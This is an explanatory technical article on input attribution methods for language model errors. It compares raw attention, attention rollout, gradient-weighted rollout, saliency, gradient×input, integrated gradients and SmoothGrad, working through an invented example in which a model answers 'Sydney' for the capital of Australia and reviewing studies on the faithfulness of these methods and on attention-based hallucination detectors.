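# Relevance propagation, gradients and attention as explanations of language model errors

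## What it means to explain a wrong output

Input attribution methods try to identify which parts of a text led a language model to a particular output. Given a model, a prompt and a word from the model's reply, a method assigns each word of the prompt a score. A high score means that the word contributed strongly to the output. Developers use these scores to look for the source of mistakes, to check whether an answer rests on a document the user supplied, and to spot text that someone has planted in a prompt to mislead the model. The scores often differ widely between methods, and researchers disagree about which method best reflects what happens inside the model.

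Suppose a user types "The capital of Australia is" and the model continues with "Sydney" instead of the correct answer, "Canberra".

The example is invented, but language models do make errors of this kind. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, compared the answers of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, with how often two names appear in the same document of its training data. GPT-J named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, when the test's answer was Nokia, and Tokyo as the place where Yutaka Abe died, when the test's answer was Kyoto. In both cases, the wrong answer appears with the subject in more documents than the right answer does, as it did in 38 per cent of all GPT-J's failures. Sydney, the larger and more famous city, would fit this pattern. But we cannot tell from a count over the training data which words in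 this prompt mattered, or how.

### How a transformer arrives at "Sydney"

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. (The example treats each word as one token.) For every token in its vocabulary, the model stores a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding. It starts by looking up the embeddings of the tokens in the prompt. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass these embeddings through a stack of layers. At each layer, every position in the text has its own vector, the hidden state, which begins as the embedding and gradually takes in information from the surrounding text.

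After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state at the final position, which holds "is", and compares it with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a logit, the raw score of that token as the next one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

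If the software always picks the most probable token, then "Sydney" had a higher logit than "Canberra". The logit difference is the logit of the wrong token minus that of the right one. A difference of 1 makes "Sydney" about 2.7 times as probable as "Canberra". If the software draws at random, "Sydney" can come out by chance even when "Canberra" has the higher logit, and then there is no preference for "Sydney" to explain. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, a study of failures on standard benchmarks, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by always taking the most probable token. They also discarded errors with a logit difference of 1 or less, partly because differences in numerical precision alone can shift logits by about 0.5.

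Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, each of which computes a vector and adds it to the hidden state. The hidden state is therefore the sum of the embedding and all the block outputs so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream.

Attention moves information from one position to another. Without it, the vector at "is" would hold no trace of "Australia". Each layer has many attention heads working side by side, and each head computes three vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The head measures how well the query at the current position *i* matches the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*, turns these matches into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values:

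$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and the value, $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and $o_i$ is the head's output. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each position $i$. A word in the prompt can affect a head by supplying content through its value vector, or by changing the queries and keys, which determine how the head divides its weight among the positions. Attribution methods differ in how they treat the second effect.

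The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Before each block, a normalization step rescales the hidden state to a standard size, so each entry's effect depends on the size of all the others. The non-linear function, the normalization and the softmax make attribution hard. If a network only added numbers and multiplied them by constants, we could calculate exactly what share of a logit came from each word.

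In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) traced how such a network processes short factual prompts, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b. Because the residual stream is a running sum and the last step from it to the logits is close to linear, they could compute how much each head raised the logit of a given answer. Some heads read from the subject and raise the logits of words associated with it, whatever the question. On a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, one such head still raised "basketball". Other heads read from the words that state the relation and raise many answers of the fitting type, such as many cities after "has the capital city". The right answer normally gets the highest logit because both kinds of head raise it.

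On this picture, the model would answer "Sydney" because "Australia" raises both "Sydney" and "Canberra", while "capital" raises "Canberra" along with other capitals, but too weakly to put "Canberra" ahead. This explanation goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest logits. An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to an actual error. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly completed with "Austin". When they suppressed a group of internal features that promote naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. The researchers forced this mistake, so it does not prove that natural ones arise in the same way, but it does show that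 weakening the contribution of "capital" can produce one.

### What one may want to learn from an error

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a form of attribution that gives each input token one number estimating its importance for the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish this narrow task from explanation in general, which can also take the form of rules, examples or descriptions of what would have changed the result. An attribution might show that "capital" contributed little, but it would not show why.

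The explanation of an error depends heavily on which quantity one attributes. Scores for the logit of "Sydney" alone would give credit to every word that makes a city name likely, including words that help "Canberra" just as much. Contrastive attribution removes this shared part by attributing the difference between the logit of the error token, the first wrong token the model writes, and the logit of a contrast token, a better one for the same place. A positive score means that a word pushed the model towards the error token, and a negative score means that it pushed towards the contrast token. Tan and colleagues accept a contrast token only if the model's answer is correct after they substitute it for the error token.

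Explaining an error means looking both for words that pushed towards it, as "Australia" may have in the Sydney case, and for words that pushed towards the right output but too weakly. Tan and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, was asked to repeat an instruction and then suggest names for a tonic in double angle brackets. The model repeated the instruction correctly, but then wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, where it should have opened a bracket. The word "brackets" and the bracket symbol both had substantial negative scores, meaning that they pushed towards the bracket, but "First" outweighed them, and the logit difference came to 5.25.

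A model may also ignore a word that should have affected its output. The same model was asked to write a travel plan without commas, but put a comma after its opening phrase. The word "commas" in the instruction had no negative score, whereas in the larger Qwen3-4B it had a clear one. Ignored words are the hardest to find because nothing in the scores marks them, so someone has to know beforehand which word should have mattered.

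### Faithful and plausible explanations

That last step involves human judgement, which creates a risk of confusing plausibility with faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a judge who would be better off without the explanation that accompanies a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the explanation looks sensible but misdescribes the model.

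An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting errors, though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation.

Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse when an answer is correct. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra", a reader expects high scores on "capital" and "Australia", and the model probably did depend on those words. If it answers "Sydney", a faithful explanation may still give the highest score to "Australia", a sensible word to rely on, even though the reader expects the explanation to look wrong too. The fault then lies in what the model does with the word, which depends on its weights, the numbers fixed in training, and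 scores on the prompt cannot show this. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a method should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. They therefore reject tests of faithfulness that compare scores with human annotations of the words that should matter, since such annotations describe how a good reader would use the text, not how the model does.

A faithful explanation may also highlight almost nothing. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied prompts that contain a passage supporting the answer. If the model has already learned the same fact in training, the passage can score near zero, because the model would have given the same answer without it. They trained Llama 3 8B on material that also appeared in the prompts and compared the rankings of passages before and after training. For four methods that depend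 largely on removing text, the overlap was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, since the passage supports the answer either way. But if faithfulness means showing what the model relied on, the low score seems correct because the model did not need the passage, though it leaves the user with almost no explanation.

Explanation methods can fail to show why an error occurred. In a mathematics problem, Qwen3-0.6B calculated the twentieth power of 1.0175 as far as 1.4, then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Tan and colleagues could not determine why from either the scores on the input or a trace through the layers. The prompt contained all the words the model needed, and the error happened in the calculation.

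Jacovi and Goldberg point out that perfect faithfulness is unattainable, because a short list of scores leaves out most of what a large network does. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

### Checking a score by removing words

Leave-one-out (LOO) tests whether a token mattered by removing it, running the model again and recording the change in the output. In the Sydney case, one would delete "capital" and measure the logit difference again. If the difference rises, "capital" had been counteracting the error. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, consider this perhaps the simplest notion of importance and the easiest to interpret. It is slow, though, because a prompt of a thousand tokens needs a thousand extra runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show that far fewer runs can give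 a good estimate, provided the output responds smoothly enough when one fades tokens out.

A deletion test uses the same idea to evaluate other methods. It removes tokens in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and measures how fast the output changes. If the scores are faithful, the first few removals should cause most of the change. Both procedures share a weakness, because a prompt with missing tokens is usually unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change because the text is strange. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this problem central to its definition of faithfulness, which requires that scores predict the effect of an intervention and that training has prepared the model for that intervention. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which trains models to cope with missing tokens, so they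 have an interest in the point, but it also holds for ordinary models.

### Three ways to get scores without removing anything

Most attribution methods are designed to avoid the repeated runs, and their explanations disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both gave the same order of importance.

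Attention methods treat a token with a large attention weight as influential. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) acknowledge that a plain average of the weights over all heads is unreliable, but they defend using attention if the method learns from removal experiments how much to count each head. Such a method does about as well as methods that remove text repeatedly, and it takes much less computation.

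Gradient methods compute how the output would respond to a tiny change in each token's embedding. Their defenders justify them by the axioms they satisfy, especially integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Its scores sum exactly to the difference in output between the two inputs, and two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. Sarpong and Commey stress that these guarantees are theorems and do not depend on a particular model or dataset. Madsen and colleagues object that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a person who asks about a word usually wants to know what the output would be without it.

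Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score backwards through the network, using a rule for each kind of layer, until each input token has a share. Tan and colleagues chose AttnLRP, a version for transformers, as the most faithful method available. They base this choice mainly on tests by AttnLRP's inventors, and add their own comparison on failures.

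## Reading the attention weights

Attention weights are the cheapest scores to obtain, since the model has to compute them to write anything at all. In the Sydney example, the next word depends on the hidden state at "is", so one looks up how much weight "is" gave to each position in the prompt. Every head in every layer has its own set of weights. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads and therefore 1,024 sets, which the simplest method averages:

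$$r_j = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{\ell h}_{Tj}$$

Here $T$ is the last position, $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $r_j$ is the score of token $j$. Some researchers average only over the heads of the last layer. Both versions are called raw attention.

### Tracing weights back to words

Raw attention gives scores to positions, and after the first layer the vector at a position can contain information from several words. For example, the vector at "Australia" already contains information from "capital". If a head in layer 20 gives that position a large weight, some of the information it picks up may have come from "capital", but the score goes to "Australia".

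Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to correct for this mixing by following the weights down through all the layers. It first averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $\bar A^{\ell}$, whose row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to the others. Then it adds the identity matrix $I$, because each position also keeps its own vector in the residual stream, and halves the result so that every row still adds up to 1. Finally it multiplies the layers together:

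$$\tilde A^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar A^{\ell} + I\right), \qquad R = \tilde A^{L}\,\tilde A^{L-1}\cdots\tilde A^{1}$$

The last row of $R$ holds the scores. A token's score is the product of the weights along each path from that token to the final position, summed over all such paths.

In this example, a two-layer model processes only the tokens "capital", "Australia" and "is". In the top layer, "is" gives them weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. In the bottom layer, "Australia" gives 0.6 to "capital" and 0.4 to itself, and "is" gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The top layer alone would score "Australia" seven times as high as "capital". Rollout gives 0.305 to "Australia", 0.215 to "capital" and 0.48 to "is" itself. The gap between "Australia" and "capital" is smaller because much of what "is" received from the position of "Australia" had come from "capital" one layer earlier. Rollout's equal split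 between attention and residual stream is a convention, and in a real model the attention output may be much larger or smaller than the vector it is added to.

Gradient-weighted rollout adds information about the output. For a chosen output $y$, such as the logit of "Sydney", it computes how much $y$ would change if a given attention weight rose slightly. It multiplies each weight by this gradient, sets negative products to zero, and averages over heads:

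$$G^{\ell} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{\ell h}} \odot A^{\ell h}\right)^{+}, \qquad R_y = G^{L}\,G^{L-1}\cdots G^{1}$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the plus sign keeps only positive values. A head that gives "Australia" a large weight now counts only if that weight raises $y$, so "Sydney" and "Canberra" can get different explanations. Chefer, Gur and Wolf published this method in 2021, along with a variant that replaces the attention weight in the product with a relevance score from LRP.

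### The case for attention

Only attention carries information between positions, so "capital" could not affect the answer if every later position gave it zero weight in every head. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but a word whose weights are tiny everywhere has little influence unless its value vectors are very large. Unlike attention weights, leave-one-out is not directly connected to the run that produced the error, because it measures what the model does with a different prompt.

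Obtaining the weights also takes little extra computation. Fast implementations of attention do not store them, so some software has to compute them a second time, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their attention-based method still took less than half as long as a single run of the model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) extracted the weights at every step while Llama-2-13B was generating text and fed them to a small network that checks for errors. The procedure slowed the model by 6 to 8 per cent.

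Attention can also do well in tests. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, trained BERT and two similar transformers to classify texts from five datasets. They then removed words from each text, highest-scoring first, until the classifier changed its decision. On news articles, they had to remove 43 per cent of the text when they used the last layer's attention as the score, 64 per cent when they used gradient×input, and 67 per cent when they removed words at random. Attention beat gradient×input on four datasets and tied on the fifth, and it beat integrated gradients on all five. This is good evidence for attention in classifiers, but it may not carry over to a language model that picks a wrong word from a vocabulary of many thousands, because these classifiers chose among a few labels and were mostly right.

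### Is attention explanation?

Two papers from 2019 shaped the debate about whether attention weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly used a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and the network bases its prediction on that average, so each prediction has only one set of attention weights.

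Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention shows which words matter, it should roughly agree with other measures of importance. They compared it with gradients and leave-one-out, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had a correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, both correlations were below 0.15. Gradients and leave-one-out correlated more strongly with each other than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. But when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple network in which each hidden state depends on only one word, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Mixing between positions therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement, and transformers mix positions in every layer.

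Jain and Wallace also expected different weights to lead to a different prediction. The network gave "waste" a high weight in a review that called a film "a waste of time", and classified the review as negative. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the output unchanged. They found a set that emphasized "was" instead, and the output was 0.01 with both sets, on a scale where 0 is negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that highlighting either word is misleading, since "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

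Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiment convincing but rejected the second argument. They pointed out that the network had learned its attention layer together with its other parts, whereas Jain and Wallace had detached that layer and inserted weights that no trained network had produced. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each review. An average review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to keep a single output the same, and its success is unsurprising. Even if a second set of weights would give the same answer, the first can still be one valid explanation among several.

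Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal and retrained the network. On the two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell by less than 0.01, which means that the network hardly needed attention there. "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they wrote, and dropped both datasets. On hospital records of diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
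- They trained the same network eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway. For short film reviews they were stable. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, so extreme alternative weights mean less there.
- They gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On diabetes it scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with equal ones.
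- They trained whole networks to make the same predictions with weights as different as possible. Such networks exist, but their weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. In the simple network, the new weights also did much worse on three of four datasets, for example 0.503 on diabetes.

The result with the simpler network shows that attention weights are not arbitrary, but it does not establish that they are faithful. Weights can mark words that are useful for a task in general even when the network that produced them relied on something else in a particular case. The evidence from Jain and Wallace is also limited. Low agreement with gradients counts against attention only to the extent that gradients are right, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is enough to interpret a network. Neither side looked at wrong predictions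 separately. Both sides accept that attention often ranks words quite differently from the other methods, so anyone who uses it to explain an error has to give a reason for preferring its ranking.

### Attention patterns that predict errors

Attention may differ between right and wrong answers. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, treat a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. If the question asks what year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born, the constraint is his name. They recorded the attention weight from the last position to the constraint in each head, taking the highest value if the constraint spanned several tokens. The Llama-2 models were more often right when the constraint received more attention.

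Yuksekgonul and colleagues then trained a linear classifier, SAT Probe, to predict from these weights whether an answer is correct. They tested it on ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts and on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so that 0.5 is chance. They compared it with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. These are the results for the 13-billion model on questions with one constraint:

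| Question about | Attention | Confidence | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a person's mother tongue | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| a person's citizenship | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| a basketball player's year of birth | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| a football team's founding year | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| a song's performer | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| a company's headquarters | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| a film's director | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

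Confidence did better on five of the seven, but it gives only one number for the whole answer. SAT Probe can also predict which constraint the answer breaks. When the prompt asked for a word that starts with one letter and ends with another, the probe's AUROC was 0.93 for predicting failures on the first letter and 0.61 for the last. This comes close to detecting an ignored word, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues had to give the probe the locations of the constraints.

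Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied answers that contradict or go beyond a document in the prompt, which they call contextual hallucinations. For each head and each step, they compute a lookback ratio:

$$\mathrm{LR}^{\ell h}_t = \frac{A^{\ell h}_t(\text{context})}{A^{\ell h}_t(\text{context}) + A^{\ell h}_t(\text{new})}$$

Each attention head's ratio compares the average weight on a prompt token with the average weight on a token the model has already written. The researchers had the chat version of Llama-2-7B write 1,000 summaries and answer 2,655 questions, and used GPT-4o to mark the unsupported passages. In a sample of 70 summaries, GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the ratios of all 1,024 heads.

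When Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on questions and tested it on summaries, it reached an AUROC of 0.853, against 0.836 for the best classifier built on hidden states. When they trained on summaries and tested on questions, it scored lower, at 0.820 against 0.847. Its advantage was clearer on fixed windows of eight tokens, which are closer to how one would use it in practice. It scored about 0.66 on the task it had not been trained on, while the classifiers built on hidden states stayed below 0.60.

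In the classifier, more weight on the prompt went with correct text for some heads and with hallucination for others, so too little weight on the document does not by itself explain hallucination. The AUROC on summaries fell to 0.651 when the classifier used only the ten strongest heads of the first kind, and to 0.595 when it used only the ten strongest of the second. Chuang and colleagues guess that heads of the second kind keep the text consistent with what the model has already written. Averaging over all heads would cancel out much of this signal.

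The pattern also differs from one model to another. Bar-Shalom and colleagues computed the lookback ratios for a single hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and in Mistral-7B, which has the same number of layers and heads. The correlation between matching heads was 0.04. They then trained Lookback Lens on five models and tested it on a sixth, holding out each model in turn. It averaged 0.515, barely above chance and worse than the 0.598 they got from token probabilities. Chuang and colleagues had transferred it from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B, but only after fitting a map from the heads of one model to those of the other.

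Bar-Shalom and colleagues' own detector, LEMON, does not depend on the order of the heads within a layer. It scored 0.694 on unseen models, or 0.656 without token probabilities as an extra input. On ten models that answered questions from memory, it averaged 0.677, against 0.538 for token probabilities. Attention therefore carries some information about errors that is common to many models, even when they answer without a source document. But the scores are modest, and a graph neural network that combines the weights of all heads and tokens is hard for a user to interpret.

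### Learning which heads to count

The detectors above estimate whether an answer is wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use attention to estimate which part of the prompt an answer depended on, by giving each head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$. The score of a token or sentence $s$ is then

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,\bar a^{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\bar a^{\ell h}(s)$ is the weight that the head gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 prompts with the model's answers and made 32 versions of each, hiding a random half of the sources every time. They then chose the coefficients for which the scores best predicted how probable the original answer remained. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Coefficients from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as coefficients trained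 on the task itself.

In one example, the question is about a football player's shortest field goal. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered correctly that it was 21 yards and listed all three distances. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to exactly these numbers in the text, while heads in layers 6 and 25 gave high weights to unrelated words. The plain average over all heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, and it did poorly on this model in general. The learned version consistently beat both the plain average and a gradient method that uses only the size of the gradient.

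The comparison with gradients is slightly unfair because Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained and tested their method on removals, whereas the gradient method had no training.

### What attention leaves out of an error

None of this work shows that weak attention causes mistakes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that attention to a basketball player's name also predicts how well known the player is, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. A model has probably learned little about an obscure player, and this alone could produce both the low weights and the wrong year. One could test this by raising the weights on the name and checking whether the answer improves, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave for later work. Chuang and colleagues used their classifier to raise the share of correct summaries on another dataset from 49.0 to 58.6 per cent, but they did this by sampling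 eight continuations at a time and keeping the one with the best score, without changing any attention weights.

Suppose, however, that one only wants to know which words pushed the model towards "Sydney". Leaving aside the final normalization, a head in the last layer adds the following amount to the logit difference through position $j$:

$$a_{Tj}\;\,(v_j W_O)\cdot(u_{\text{Sydney}} - u_{\text{Canberra}})$$

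Here $W_O$ is the matrix that turns the head's output into an addition to the residual stream, and the two vectors $u$ are the output vectors of the two words. (The feed-forward block that follows can add an indirect effect.) Raw attention includes only $a_{Tj}$, but the second factor determines whether a word promotes or counteracts the error. If "capital" and "Australia" both have a weight of 0.3, and the second factor is −2 for "capital" and +2 for "Australia", raw attention gives them the same score even though "capital" counteracts the error exactly as much as "Australia" promotes it.

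Raw attention also gives the same scores for every possible next word, because all the words in the vocabulary share one attention pattern at each step. When Chuang and colleagues wanted to steer the model with their classifier, it therefore could not be used to choose between single words, and they had to compare longer pieces of text. Contrastive explanations are impossible with raw attention for the same reason, since the map for "Sydney" minus the map for "Canberra" is zero everywhere. Rollout has the same defect, as does the learned method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues if the answer is a single token, although that method's coefficients could in principle make a score negative.

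In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often attention weights mislead because they have no sign. They removed the word or image region with the highest score and checked whether the model became less confident in its prediction, as a positive score implies. With raw attention, confidence rose instead in 31 per cent of restaurant and business reviews, 28 per cent of news articles and 40 per cent of questions about images. In these cases, the highest-scoring part of the input was evidence against the prediction. Multiplying attention by its gradient cut the figures to 2, 3 and 6 per cent. The models were all classifiers, and the test did not separate right predictions from wrong ones. The problem is probably at least as serious for errors, because the input often contains evidence for the right answer when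 a model gets something wrong.

A partial remedy is to multiply each weight by the length of the transformed value vector, so that a high weight on a near-zero vector counts for little. But a length has no direction either, and Liu and colleagues found that this version had the wrong sign about as often as the raw weights. It also made little difference in predicting errors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried a similar measure in their probe and got nearly the same results as with the raw weights.

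None of these maps include the feed-forward blocks. According to earlier research described by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the feed-forward blocks at the position of a name retrieve what the model has learned about it, and attention then carries the result to the end of the prompt. If the blocks at "Australia" retrieve something that favours Sydney, attention will carry it just as it would the right fact, so the map could look the same for a right and a wrong answer.

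Gradient-weighted rollout solves more of these problems than any other method based on attention. When $y$ is the logit difference, the gradient with respect to $a_{Tj}$ in the last layer contains the factor that raw attention omits, including its sign. The gradient also passes through all the later feed-forward blocks. But the standard version sets negative products to zero, so a word that pushed towards "Canberra" disappears from the explanation unless one runs the method again with the difference reversed. The method also takes the attention weights as given. If "capital" mattered because it changed the queries and made several heads turn to "Australia", the method still credits "Australia". It also takes much more computation than reading the attention weights, because the gradient requires a backward pass through the model, which on Llama-3.1-8B took more than eight times as long as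 Cohen-Wang and colleagues' attention scores.

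## Following the gradient

Gradient-weighted rollout measures how the output would respond to a change in an attention weight. Gradient methods instead measure how it would respond to a change in the input words. A word cannot change by a small amount, but each number in its embedding can. The gradient of an output $y$ with respect to the embedding $x_j$ of token $j$ lists how fast $y$ would rise or fall as each of these numbers increased. Software computes the gradients for all tokens with one run of the model and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output down to the embeddings. To explain the Sydney error, one would choose the logit difference between "Sydney" and "Canberra" as $y$.

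### Saliency and gradient×input

Saliency is the length of the gradient:

$$s_j = \left\lVert \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} \right\rVert$$

Saliency shows where a small change in the input would affect the output most. It is the length of a gradient vector, which is never negative, so it does not show whether a word pushes the output towards "Sydney" or "Canberra".

Gradient×input takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding:

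$$g_j = x_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}$$

The score $g_j$ estimates how much token $j$ contributed to the output $y$. If $y$ were a weighted sum of the numbers in the embeddings, the gradient would consist of the weights, and $g_j$ would be exactly the amount that token $j$ adds. In a real network, the gradient is only the slope at the given prompt, so $g_j$ is the amount by which $y$ would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed constant.

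Saliency and gradient×input can disagree completely. Suppose an embedding has two entries, 4 and 3, and the gradient is 0.3 for the first and −0.4 for the second. The saliency is 0.5, but gradient×input is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The output would change if the embedding changed, but the embedding's current value contributes nothing. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) recommend calling the length of the gradient "sensitivity" and reserving "saliency" for contribution scores such as gradient×input, which is the opposite of the more common usage.

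### Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

Both scores fail when the output has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so saliency and gradient×input are also zero, even though changing $x$ from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

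Integrated gradients (IG) is their solution. One chooses a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, moves in a straight line from there to the real input, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

In the example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

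This works in general because adding up the slope along a path gives the difference in height between its ends. The scores of all tokens therefore satisfy

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j = y(x) - y(x')$$

This property is called completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) write in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that it gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of 0.8 for "Australia" means that the word accounts for 0.8 of the logit difference. Completeness requires the function to be sufficiently smooth. Sundararajan and colleagues stated this condition too loosely, but the smooth functions in most current language models meet the stricter version.

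Software replaces the integral with an average over a number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output, and add points if the two differ.

SmoothGrad averages gradients too, but around the prompt instead of along a path. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, give a version for text, which adds random noise to the embeddings $N$ times:

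$$\mathrm{SG}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y(x+\epsilon_k)}{\partial x_j}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Adding up the squares of the entries then gives one score per token. SmoothGrad measures the output's average sensitivity in a region whose size depends on $\sigma$, which is useful when the gradient fluctuates wildly. For example, the function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. Averaging the slope over a small region gives about 1, which describes the function much better. But SmoothGrad does not solve saturation, because the average is still zero if the whole region is flat. Its scores also do not add up to any particular quantity.

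### The case for gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted experiments, so they derived IG from axioms, which are properties that any good method should have. If an explanation looks wrong, either the model or the method may be at fault, and deletion tests give the model unnatural inputs.

One of these is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for explanations to depend on which weights it produced. Gradients meet this requirement automatically. Although the chain rule passes through a network's intermediate steps, the resulting derivative depends only on the function the network computes. IG uses only gradients, so it is also invariant, but LRP is not.

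How much this matters depends on what one wants to explain. If attribution is meant to identify which inputs the output depends on, the internal steps are irrelevant. But Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by how the model reached its output, and two networks can reach the same output in different ways. Under that definition, explanations of the two networks could reasonably differ.

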